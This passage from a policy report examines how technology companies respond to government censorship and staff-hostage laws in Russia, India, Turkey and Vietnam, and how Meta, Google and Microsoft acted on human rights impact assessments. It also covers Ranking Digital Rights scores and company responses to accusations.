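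Google and Apple gave in on the same day, although only Google belonged to the GNI. The fourth GNI assessment cycle also covered this period, and Google satisfied the GNI's board.

### Why governments want local staff

In 2021 Russia ordered 13 of the world's largest technology companies to keep employees in the country, according to *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown* (Miller and Menn, 2022). Brazil, Poland, India, Turkey, Vietnam and Pakistan had similar rules or were considering them, according to an article excerpted in Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. In that article, Jason Pielemeier, then the GNI's policy director, called them "hostage-taking laws".

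Germany already required a local representative for dealing with hate speech. The requirement is reasonable in itself, because courts need somebody to send papers to and users need somebody to complain to. The danger depends on what else the state can do to that person. *Big Tech in India has a new recruiting challenge* (Mukherji, 2021) reported that India's rules of February 2021 left companies trying to fill compliance jobs that carried a risk of prison. Access Now describes Egyptian rules under which a platform would have to appoint a representative within six months and remove anything contrary to public morality or Egyptian traditions. The penalties include blocking and fines of up to $100,000 per violation.

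Turkey's 2020 law penalized large social networks that did not establish a presence in the country. The penalties escalated from fines to an advertising ban and then to bandwidth cuts of up to 90 percent. Twitter did not comply until March 2021, two months after the advertising ban took effect, when it agreed to set up a Turkish company.

Having local staff makes it harder for a company to refuse a government's demands, because the government can punish employees for the refusal. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, which a large company can treat as a business expense, but an arrest harms one person who probably had no say in the decision. An arrest can also happen overnight, while a court challenge takes months or years. Transparency reports don't count officials' visits to employees' homes.

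The usual safeguards don't help much when a government threatens local staff to make headquarters act. Keeping local staff away from decisions about content, as Yahoo did in Vietnam, works if the police want the employee to delete a post. In Moscow, the agents wanted action from headquarters in California, so the executive's own authority hardly mattered.

The surest defence against threats to staff is to have none in the country, and as of 2024 the large Western social networks had none in Vietnam. ARTICLE 19 considers TikTok especially exposed because it has an office there. When Vietnam began to require a licence and a local office for video services in 2022, Netflix prepared to open an office and Amazon withdrew Prime Video, presumably to avoid opening one.

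### VPN apps in Russia

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and much of the independent press, and many Russians used VPNs to reach them. In July 2024, Apple removed 25 VPN services from its Russian store at the request of the regulator, Roskomnadzor, according to The Record's *Apple reportedly removes 25 VPN services from Russian App Store*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple removes nearly 60 additional VPNs from its Russian App Store* (2024) reported that GreatFire, the group that tested Bing in China, had found nearly 60 more gone by mid-September, for a total of 98 unavailable VPN apps. GreatFire suggested on its Apple Censorship site that Apple might be going further than the regulator had asked.

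A simpler explanation is that Roskomnadzor may have made more demands than it announced. Apple attributes 171 app removals in Russia in 2024 to government demands, enough to cover all 98 VPNs. Users couldn't learn this until Apple published its annual figures, and Apple still doesn't name the apps.

Apple removed seven apps in Russia in 2022 and 12 in 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). In 2025 it removed 1,213 there, more than half of the 2,045 it removed worldwide at governments' request, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Vietnam came second with 335 and China third with 196. The Russian investigative outlet iStories believes most of the apps removed in Russia were VPNs, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026).

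Apple continued the removals in 2026, taking down three VPN clients in March and another, Happ, in June, though Happ came back a few days later. In October it removed Incy, one of the apps people had been using instead of Happ (The Moscow Times, *Apple возобновила зачистку VPN по требованиям Роскомнадзора*, 2026). Incy runs no servers of its own, and users enter the settings of a server they have found or set up themselves, so Roskomnadzor was now targeting general-purpose tools as well as VPN services.

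Apple said in late 2024 that it might have to close its app store in Russia if it disobeyed Russian law, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay. The risk of closure deserves some weight, because most iPhone owners have nowhere else to get apps. But each VPN Apple removes makes the store less useful to Russians, who use VPNs to reach most of what the government blocks.

Google received 801 demands in 2025 to remove tools for getting around Russia's blocks. As of spring 2026 it had mostly resisted such requests, according to TechRadar's *Apple removes AdGuard’s TrustTunnel from Russian App Store amid censorship push*. GNI membership alone can't explain this resistance, because Google was also a member in 2021, when it removed the voting app. Since then its Russian subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy and most of its employees had left the country, so agents had far fewer people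 to visit. Removing an app from Google's store also achieves less, because Android users can install apps from elsewhere. The war changed much else, but Google's record in Russia is still the best evidence here that a company can refuse more demands once its staff are out of the government's reach.

### Twitter and X in court

Twitter, now X, has gone to court against government orders more visibly than most of its competitors, both before and after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In July 2022 it sued the Indian government over orders to block accounts and posts. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in June 2023 and made the company pay 5 million rupees.

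In 2025, X challenged Sahyog, a portal that Indian officials use to send takedown notices to platforms. Under Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act, the government can order a platform to block content if it follows certain safeguards. Officials issue the Sahyog notices under Section 79(3)(b), which covers when a platform loses its immunity for what users post. X argued that this section gives officials no power to issue blocking orders.

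The court rejected the challenge in September 2025. It held that X, an American company without a registered office in India, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) called the reasoning weak, since the constitution's guarantee of equality does cover foreign companies. The ruling means that a company like X, which has the money to sue, must leave free speech claims to Indian users, who may not know enough to bring them. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reported that officials were using Section 79(3)(b) to remove posts from X and Meta's platforms with little transparency or legal recourse.

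X appealed, but in July 2026 the Supreme Court froze its appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an order requiring it to join the portal (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). Four years of litigation had produced no ruling that limited the government's power to remove posts.

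X told the court that it had complied with 26,641 (91.49 percent) of the 29,118 removal requests it received from Indian officials in the first half of 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X cited the figure to rebut the judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law.

Compliance seems to have risen after Musk bought Twitter. In 2023, the news site Rest of World looked at the government requests that Twitter had disclosed to a public database. It found that Twitter had fully complied with about 83 percent of them in Musk's first six months, compared with about half in the year before. Those figures cover every country, so they aren't directly comparable with the Indian figure, and part of the increase could come from a different mix of requests. Musk had also cut the staff who dealt with such problems. A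 Pakistani activist with a direct line to Twitter for urgent cases told Rappler that the company had become less responsive.

X has taken a similar approach in Turkey. In August 2026, an Istanbul court ordered it to block the account of the presidential campaign office of Ekrem Imamoglu, the city's jailed mayor, on national security and public order grounds. The account had about 225,700 followers. X blocked it within Turkey, published the order and said it was challenging it in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026). Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reported that Turkey blocked nearly 5,000 X accounts over three months that autumn, including those of journalists and LGBTI+ groups.

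Complying first and suing afterwards protects X's business and preserves its legal challenge. How much this helps users depends on how quickly the courts rule. Getting its account back after the campaign would be of little use to Imamoglu's office.

### How to read a transparency report

Most of the numbers above come from companies' own reports. The figure that gets quoted most is the compliance rate, the share of demands that a company accepted, and it can easily mislead. Consider an invented company with these results:

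| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Government demands | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Compliance rate | 50% | 40% |
| Posts removed | 500 | 1,600 |
| Demands refused | 500 | 2,400 |

For simplicity, each demand concerns one post. Users lost more than three times as many posts as the year before, yet the company could truthfully announce that its compliance rate had fallen by ten percentage points and that it had refused nearly five times as many demands. The total number of posts removed is closer to what users experience than the compliance rate, which describes how the company treats an average demand.

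The rate could have fallen because the government sent many careless or duplicate demands in the second year, rather than because the company judged demands more strictly.

Real demands also vary widely in size. Vietnam's removal requests to Google in 2021 and 2022 covered an average of 37 items each. The order against Imamoglu's office counts as one demand, though it removed a whole campaign account. Counts of removed apps also give TikTok the same weight as a little-known VPN. Apple's figures for 2025 include 39 removals in the United States, all of apps from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Apple restored them that February.

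Some censorship never appears in the figures. Force 47, a Vietnamese military unit with supposedly 10,000 members, promotes the government's views online. It and allied civilian groups report critics to Facebook en masse for breaking the platform's own rules. Facebook doesn't count the resulting removals as government demands, which may be why its totals for Vietnam are lower than for some neighbouring countries.

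A useful report would give the number of demands, the number of items they covered, the number of items removed and the legal grounds. It would also include any removals made under the company's own rules because an official complained. Threats to staff or to the network should be disclosed too, at least once the people involved are safe.

### Do careful procedures reduce harm?

The GNI advises companies to ask for written orders, read them narrowly and block content only in the country concerned, in order to preserve as much speech as possible. Critics can answer that this makes censorship orderly, because governments learn to issue orders that meet the requirements and companies can then remove content with a clear conscience.

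The best evidence is for limiting a block to the country that demands it. Apple removes an app only where the government demanding it has jurisdiction, and Navalny's voting app stayed available outside Russia. This limit matters to exiles, foreign reporters and everyone else abroad, as became clear when Bing's Chinese filter affected users outside China. But the limit did little for the voting app, because nearly everyone who needed it was in Russia. People inside a country can often get around a local block with a VPN, so Apple's removal of VPN apps in Russia makes local blocks there harder to escape.

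Insisting on a written order helps when somebody can use the document. X could publish the Turkish order and contest it. In Russia, Apple and Google ignored an order from 19 August, then changed their minds because agents delivered a threat in person.

Companies cannot read a blocking order narrowly if it doesn't identify the content at issue. In September 2026, a court in the Turkish city of Mersin blocked the whole X account of the Media and Law Studies Association, a press freedom group. According to the group's appeal to the Constitutional Court, the order cited national security and public order but identified no offending post (Samanyolu Haber's *Medya ve Hukuk Çalışmaları Derneği, X hesabı erişim engelini Anayasa Mahkemesi'ne taşıdı* (2026)). Without that information, X could limit the block to Turkey but not to the unlawful posts.

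The critics' strongest example is India's portal, which delivers demands in writing, through an official channel and citing a section of the law. That is much of what the GNI tells companies to ask for. X received about 160 Indian requests a day in the first half of 2025 and accepted more than nine in ten. Probably nobody weighed whether each one was necessary and proportionate. In its lawsuit, X went beyond the form of the notices and disputed whether officials had the power to send them, which is a much more useful question for a company to ask.

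Governments also benefit when censorship looks lawful. After Apple and Google removed the voting app, the Kremlin's spokesman praised their "compliance with legal requirements", though agents had just threatened an executive with prison.

Still, the critics' argument doesn't show that users would be better off if companies dropped these procedures. Vietnam could have slowed Facebook whatever paperwork the company asked for, and a platform without rules limiting removals to one country might have removed the same posts worldwide. The procedures probably reduce harm when part of the audience is abroad, or when an order breaks the country's own law and a court is willing to say so. They are nearly useless when a government threatens an employee or a whole network. A company's best protection then is to have decided beforehand whom to employ in the country and which demands to refuse even if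 it has to leave.

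## What did companies do with the recommendations of their impact assessments?

An impact assessment can help a company prepare for threats to its staff or network, but only if the company acts on the recommendations. Meta (formerly Facebook) has published enough about some of its assessments for readers to follow the recommendations for years. Google has published very little about the assessments it ordered before selling cloud computing to governments, and most of what the public knows about them comes from internal documents that reached journalists.

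### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018, Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff or offices there, and it stored no data in the country. Civil society groups had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. In August 2017, the army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook then hired BSR, the consultancy that had advised Telia on leaving Central Asia, to assess Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR started work in May 2018, about nine months after the expulsions began.

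BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people, whose names they withheld for safety. Facebook published BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* in full in November 2018. Its summary lists 29 recommendations, mostly about hiring people who understood the country, enforcing Facebook's existing rules better, publishing data and supporting local groups. A few could have made money, such as looking into digital payments and bringing in a programme for women entrepreneurs. None involved switching off a feature or slowing Facebook's growth in Myanmar until it had enough people to review posts in Burmese.

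Facebook replied the same day, in a post by Warofka (2018), *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. It conceded that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. It did not respond to each recommendation, so we can't count how many it accepted. But it reported that it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and now removed misinformation that might contribute to imminent violence. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63 percent of them before users reported them, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017. These figures don't show how much hate speech remained, and BSR had not tried to judge whether Facebook's measures worked.

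The assessment was only partly responsible for Facebook's changes. Facebook had promised the extra reviewers earlier in the year, and BSR noted that some of its recommendations built on work already under way. One person told BSR that Facebook had started to take "real action" only after an open letter from civil society groups attracted attention. Facebook took its most drastic step in August 2018, while BSR was still working, when it banned 20 military individuals and organisations, including the army chief. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), which called the exercise too little and too late, links the ban to a preliminary report that a UN fact-finding mission released that month. It adds that the mission had asked Facebook for data on hate speech in Myanmar but had not received it.

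Facebook later acted on several recommendations. It was only "looking into" a human rights policy in November 2018, but it adopted one in 2021 and published its first annual human rights report in 2022. In August 2020, it said it had begun giving UN investigators evidence it had preserved in 2018.

Almost everyone BSR consulted wanted Facebook to put staff in Myanmar, because reviewers abroad missed too much. BSR agreed that this was a good long-term aim but advised waiting, since the army might retaliate against employees for the ban. It was not sure that Facebook could have banned the generals at all if it had had people within their reach. BSR also told Facebook to prepare for several political futures, including one in which the military tried to increase its power. (Telenor would have had even more use for such a plan.)

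### Four pages on India

Meta commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the company's role in spreading hate speech and incitement in India, its largest market. The work began in late 2019 and included interviews with 40 activists, academics and journalists, according to Access Now. By January 2022, Meta had still not published the assessment. APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), an open letter from rights groups, called for its publication and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was narrowing the assessment's scope.

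That July, Meta published a four-page summary in its annual human rights report. Foley Hoag had found "salient human rights risks", including advocacy of hatred that incites violence, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. Meta mentioned in the summary that the firm had made recommendations but did not disclose them, Time reported. Ritumbra Manuvie, an academic whom Foley Hoag had interviewed, called the summary a "cover up". Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it did not plan to publish anything more.

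So we cannot tell how much, if any, of Foley Hoag's advice Meta accepted. Meta had been more open about smaller markets. In May 2020, it published executive summaries of its assessments of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia, and responded to the 22 recommendations on Cambodia, according to BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020).

### Israel and Palestine, 21 recommendations

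The fullest record concerns how Meta moderated posts during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. That September, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, called for an independent study of whether Meta had treated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. BSR carried out a quicker version of an impact assessment in 2021 and 2022. An investor proposal, PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, quotes BSR's conclusion that Meta's actions "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian users' freedom of expression and other rights.

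Meta announced BSR's findings in September 2022 in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022). Of BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta accepted 10, accepted four in part, promised to study six and refused one on public research into how social media companies should apply counterterrorism law. Meta (2022) said that it took its own legal advice and did not fund legal guidance for other companies. It added that publishing its response did not mean it agreed with BSR's findings.

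Meta then reported its progress every year. It had finished four of the recommendations by September 2022. It later changed how it counted them, so the table shows those four as complete throughout.

| Progress report | Complete | In progress | Refused or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 2024 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta (2025) describes the 16 as "fully implemented", but it defines a recommendation as complete when the company has carried out all or part of what it promised, which can be much less than BSR asked for. For example, BSR wanted more staff for the channels through which trusted local groups report urgent cases. Meta's final update mentions a clearer scope and better tools but no additional staff, and counts the item as complete "in line with the spirit of the recommendation".

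Some recommendations asked Meta only to conduct a review, which left the outcome open. BSR suggested that Meta consider dropping its ban on praising dangerous organisations and keep only the bans on supporting or representing them. Meta consulted more than 100 outside experts and marked the item complete (Meta, 2023). The following year it kept the ban but replaced "praise" with the narrower term "glorification". According to Meta (2024), it also began letting users refer more freely to armed groups that fight soldiers but do not deliberately target civilians. This was a real change for people discussing a war, but it did not go as far as BSR's suggestion.

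The most useful improvements concerned language. Meta launched a classifier (a program that detects posts likely to break its rules) for hostile speech in Hebrew. In November 2024, it also introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. The system came more than two years after Meta published BSR's findings and 13 months after the war in Gaza began, when it would have been most valuable. Meta said it had already directed Arabic posts to suitable moderators more accurately during the war and had added Hebrew moderators.

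Meta completed two of the six recommendations that would have told users or the public more, compared with 14 of the other 15, which concerned its rules, staff and systems. Of the five unfinished items, Meta refused two, which were to publish the internal guidance its moderators use and to fund the legal research. It stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for penalties and dropped a plan to measure hate speech by the group it targets. The fifth item, a count of posts that Meta removes under its own rules because a government complained, is still in progress.

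The count of government complaints matters most for judging how Meta handles state pressure. Israel's State Attorney's Office, for instance, reports posts that may break Meta's rules without being illegal, and an ordinary transparency report doesn't include these removals. Meta promised the Oversight Board such figures in 2021 and was still working on them four years later. It blamed the variety of formats in which requests arrive and the lack of a system for logging them. These difficulties are plausible, but four years is a long time for a company of Meta's size to spend on them.

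Outsiders were much less satisfied than Meta's totals suggest. In October 2024, civil society groups told Meta in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that its action was insufficient and that it still moderated posts about Palestine too heavily. The investor proposal accuses Meta of having "consistently failed to implement" recommendations, including BSR's. This is too harsh a description of Meta's procedures, since the company changed many of them. But Meta's progress reports contain no error rates for Arabic or Hebrew from before and after the changes, so they can't refute the complaint that users saw little improvement.

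### Google in Saudi Arabia

In December 2020, Google announced an agreement with Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to open a cloud region (a group of data centres) in Saudi Arabia. Unlike Yahoo, which had kept its Vietnamese users' data outside Vietnam, Google proposed to store customers' data where Saudi officials could reach it.

In January 2021, Access Now and CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, asked Google what due diligence it had done for its cloud project in Saudi Arabia. Google replied the next month that it had obtained an independent human rights assessment (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Access Now, CIPPIC flag serious human rights concerns with new Google Cloud*, 2021) and had taken steps to address the matters identified, but did not specify them (Amnesty International, *Saudi Arabia*, 2021). Human Rights Watch (2021) asked how Google would vet employees with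 access to the data and how it would answer requests that were lawful in Saudi Arabia but violated human rights standards, and received much the same reply.

Google's answer could mean anything from keeping risky services out of its Saudi cloud region and turning away certain customers to changing a few clauses in a contract. In June 2022, Google's parent company, Alphabet, voted down a shareholder proposal for an assessment of its planned cloud expansion, according to Access Now's *Google Cloud*. The Saudi region opened in November 2023.

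### Google and Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. A few months earlier, Google had asked BSR to examine the deal. BSR's advice stayed secret until December 2024, when The New York Times reported it in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, an article based on internal documents.

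BSR mainly advised Google not to provide AI tools to Israel's military and other sensitive customers, to write its own AI principles into the contract, and to check that customers were using the services as intended. Those principles ruled out using Google's technology for weapons and surveillance. Google's lawyers and policy staff also warned that Israel could use the services to violate human rights, including in the West Bank.

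Google did not withhold the AI tools, although the documents show that it had done so in other countries. It asked Israel to add the AI principles to the contract, but Israel refused. Google did obtain the right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service.

The contract made it hard for Google to follow the advice to check how customers used the services. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report that predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software and noted that Google could not restrict the types of services and information the government moved to its cloud. A second internal document stated that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would apply. Soon after the contract was awarded, a lawyer from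 Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender did not let the company end its service. The right of suspension therefore looks weak, and there is no public sign that Google has used it. EFF concluded that Google had known about the risks and taken no meaningful action.

Google says it followed a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and that Israeli ministries agreed to its acceptable use policy. It also says that Nimbus "is not directed at" sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, so the clause BSR wanted would no longer match Google's policy.

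BSR identified the danger before Google signed, while the company could still walk away. Given the terms of the tender, following the advice on AI would probably have meant giving up the whole contract. Google expected $1.26 billion from it over seven years, about two-fifths of that from the defence ministry. This was small for a company with sales of $258 billion in 2021, but its cloud business was struggling to compete with Amazon's and Microsoft's. An internal estimate put the value of an Israeli data centre at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including business from banks and other private customers.

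### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

Microsoft also sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, and in 2025 it withdrew some of them.

After press reports and complaints from employees about the war in Gaza, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

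On 6 August, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft told employees that it had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, and that it had disabled some storage and AI services for the unit.

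So press reporting prompted the decision, as Microsoft largely admits. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, thanked The Guardian and explained that some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. But the second review team did not read the military's files either. It relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Microsoft must therefore already have had at least some of the evidence, and the first team had either missed it or not recognised what it meant. The second team knew what to look for because it had a precise allegation to investigate.

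The review still mattered, because without it Microsoft would have had only the conflicting accounts of a newspaper and its customer. But the decision cost Microsoft less than losing Nimbus would have cost Google, because Microsoft disabled only particular services for one unit and kept the rest of its business with the ministry. The decision also may not have helped the people whose calls were recorded. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

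Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and promised changes in five areas (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, The Guardian). They include stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously. The stricter reviews are the most promising, because they happen before Microsoft depends on the contract. But all five areas concern procedure, as do most of the GNI's recommendations. Microsoft did not publish Covington's full report, and The Decoder pointed out that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

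### Reasons for secrecy

Meta withheld the India assessment mainly because publishing it might expose its employees, or people who had spoken to Foley Hoag, to retaliation. This is a serious concern because technology companies' compliance staff can face prison in India. Meta had published the whole Myanmar assessment, but it had no employees in Myanmar who could be arrested.

ARTICLE 19's *Meta* answered that the company could remove the dangerous details and publish the rest, and should in future commission assessments written for publication. Access Now asked Meta at least to explain the risk more fully to Indian civil society groups. The critics have the stronger argument about the recommendations. BSR protected its sources in Myanmar by leaving out their names, and Meta could surely have disclosed some of Foley Hoag's advice, such as any call for more moderators in a particular language,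 without identifying anyone.

Companies also have legal reasons for caution. Meta attached disclaimers to both the Indian and the Israeli-Palestinian findings, presumably so that publishing them could not be treated in court as an admission of wrongdoing. Lawyers directed Microsoft's internal investigations, which can help a company keep the results confidential. Critics can reply that such secrecy defeats the reporting step of due diligence, and that victims may need the information a company's lawyers want to withhold.

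Customer confidentiality is another obstacle in cloud computing. Microsoft would not look at the Israeli military's data, and Israel's finance ministry treats the amended terms of Nimbus as confidential. A cloud company has good reason to promise customers privacy, since a company that looked through their files would be dangerous in other ways. But it could still publish which services it refuses to sell to military and intelligence agencies, and how often it has turned an agency down, without revealing what any customer stores.

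### Do companies refuse the expensive advice?

The public record fits the suspicion that companies accept recommendations unless they threaten revenue. Each of BSR's 21 recommendations to Meta on Israel and Palestine would have taken staff time or engineering work or caused some embarrassment, and Meta says it completed 16 of them. Facebook hired the Burmese-speaking reviewers it had promised. The two recommendations that most clearly put revenue at risk were to withhold AI from Israel's military and to make Google's AI principles part of the Nimbus contract, and neither took effect.

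But two recommendations about one contract are very weak evidence for a general rule. Google asked for the AI principles, Israel rejected them, and Google's failure was to sign the contract anyway. Foley Hoag's advice on India and the unnamed assessor's advice on Saudi Arabia could either support the rule or contradict it. Microsoft gave up some business in 2025, but it did so in response to a newspaper investigation, and it has not said whether any assessor recommended doing so.

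Leaks also distort the sample, because employees have much more reason to leak to reporters a warning that executives ignored than one they followed. If Google had declined a contract because of an assessment, the public would probably never have heard of it.

Cost doesn't fully explain Meta's record either. Meta built a system to recognise Arabic dialects but kept its moderators' existing guidance private, although publishing the guidance would have been cheaper. Bad actors could use such guidance to evade the rules, as BSR had warned in its Myanmar assessment, but BSR's recommendation to publish it excluded material that carried this risk. Meta may have been at least as worried about giving critics a standard to judge it by as about spending money.

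What consultants recommend also matters. None of BSR's published advice on Myanmar or on Israel and Palestine would have made Meta give up a market or a major source of revenue. Its advice to Google on Nimbus, which could have cost the company a billion-dollar contract, was confidential. Timing may explain the difference, since BSR examined Nimbus before Google signed, whereas Meta's products were already in use. Consultants may also be blunter when they don't expect the public to read their advice. If so, forcing companies to publish every assessment would make it easier to see which recommendations they refuse, but might also lead consultants to make their recommendations less demanding.

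## What do comparisons across many companies, and binding laws, add to the case evidence?

These cases became public largely through scandals and leaks, so they may not be typical. Comparing many companies reduces this bias, but researchers can compare only what they can observe at every company, which is mostly what the companies publish about themselves.

### How Ranking Digital Rights scores companies

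Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a non-profit research group that MacKinnon directed when it published its first index in 2015, grades the world's largest internet and telecom companies. Its researchers read each company's public policies and reports and answer a long list of questions about them. A company gets 100 points for each question its documents fully answer, 50 for a partial answer and 0 for no answer, and RDR averages the points into a percentage. A second researcher checks the answers, and the company can comment before the scores become final.

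Eleven of the questions concern due diligence on governments. They include whether the company assesses how local laws affect expression and privacy, whether it does so before entering a market, whether executives or directors consider the results, and whether an outsider verifies the work. Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) tells researchers not to expect detailed results, because assessments may contain sensitive information. The company need only disclose that it carries out assessments and what they cover. It can therefore satisfy six of the 11 questions (55 percent) by stating that it assesses how laws, existing products and new ventures affect both expression and privacy, without disclosing any findings or decisions.

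RDR looks at a company's group-wide policies and those that apply in its home market, so Microsoft's score reflects what the company tells Americans about Bing but not the filter it runs in China.

### Ten years of scores

Google led the first index with 65 percent, and only six of the 16 companies reached 50 percent, Fortune (2015) reported. Ten years later, Microsoft led 14 platforms with 50 percent, followed by Alphabet with 49 and Meta with 47, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*. RDR added questions about targeted advertising and algorithms in 2020, which lowered most scores, so the index doesn't show whether companies became more or less open over the ten years.

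Scores from 2022 to 2025 are easier to compare because Ranking Digital Rights asked the same questions. Its *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that 10 of 13 platforms improved, though most of the American ones improved only slightly. Meta gained 0.9 points. X lost 14.6, the largest fall in the index's history, and dropped from first place to seventh. It had stopped describing who oversaw human rights at the company and published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. X also seems to have complied with more government requests after Musk bought it, so its disclosure and conduct probably worsened together.

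The 2026 edition, published in June, covers 12 telecom companies instead of platforms. Telefónica scored highest, at 57 percent, and the average score rose from 29 percent in 2022 to 34 percent. All 12 companies disclosed some form of human rights assessment for the first time, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2026 RDR Index* (2026). But only AT&T, MTN and Telefónica published any data on government orders to block websites or accounts. The companies were less open about shutdowns and censorship demands than they had been four years earlier, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps among telecom* (2026).

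MTN came second overall and earned a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles government demands for data. But Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* points out that MTN leaves its Iranian affiliate out of its figures. MTN owns 49 percent of the affiliate and says it cannot influence management decisions there. MTN's first transparency report included Iran, which sent by far the most demands for user data, but the company later replaced it with a version that omitted the Iranian figures.

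Vodafone and MTN left the GNI in 2024–25. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) found that Vodafone afterwards disclosed less about its due diligence on government laws, which is modest evidence that membership had kept it more open. But Telefónica left in 2022 and still ranks first.

### Did Baidu really assess Chinese censorship?

Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) credits Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent with regular human rights impact assessments of how government rules affect expression and privacy. Taken literally, this would mean Baidu regularly studies how Chinese censorship law harms its search engine's users.

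The details support a much weaker conclusion. Alibaba said that it regularly reviews "data privacy risks related to human rights", which does not cover freedom of expression. Ranking Digital Rights' own scorecard, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited*, found that the company's new governance measures did not address freedom of expression either. Baidu said that outside human rights experts carry out due diligence across the whole company, but it hasn't said whether this includes censorship. Zhang (2025), in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, acknowledges that the Chinese companies disclosed little about the scope of their assessments.

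The companies had good financial reasons to disclose something. In 2022 Sustainalytics, a firm that rates companies for investors, downgraded Tencent and Baidu over their role in Chinese censorship. Dozens of investors then sold more than $1 billion of Tencent shares. By 2025 RDR's governance scores had risen by 21 points for Alibaba, nearly 15 for Tencent and 11 for Baidu, and Alibaba and Baidu had given RDR feedback on their results for the first time. This is better evidence that market incentives improve how companies describe their governance than that they improve the governance itself, which is how Zhang sees it. The companies mostly disclosed information about committees and risk reviews, although investors had objected to censorship. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) reports that all three remained silent about government demands to remove content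 or hand over data, and describes the effect on practice as unclear. The one partial exception was Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, which explained a little about how it handles removal requests.

Even a thorough assessment might have changed little, because Chinese companies can't openly refuse the state's demands. But they have some discretion over what they put on their blocklists. Repeating Citizen Lab's 2022 test of well-known names would show whether Baidu has become any less restrictive since it began reporting due diligence, which its annual reports can't show.

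RDR's decision to measure disclosure is reasonable, because outsiders can check disclosure at every company and a published commitment gives users and investors something to hold the company to. But it is a mistake for readers, or for RDR in its own summary, to treat a company's statement that it carries out assessments as proof that it does.

### Which companies answer accusations?

Answering an accusation is only slightly closer to actual conduct than publishing a policy on a website. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre collects allegations from the press and civil society and invites the companies to respond. From 2013 to 2023 it sent more than 700 invitations to over 300 technology companies and received responses to 48 percent, a lower rate than for companies in clothing, natural resources or food. The rate fell from 57 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2023. Apple, which received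 13 invitations, and Telegram, which received 11, never responded.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* also breaks the figures down by what companies had signed or published. The groups overlap:

| Companies | Invitations answered |
|---|---|
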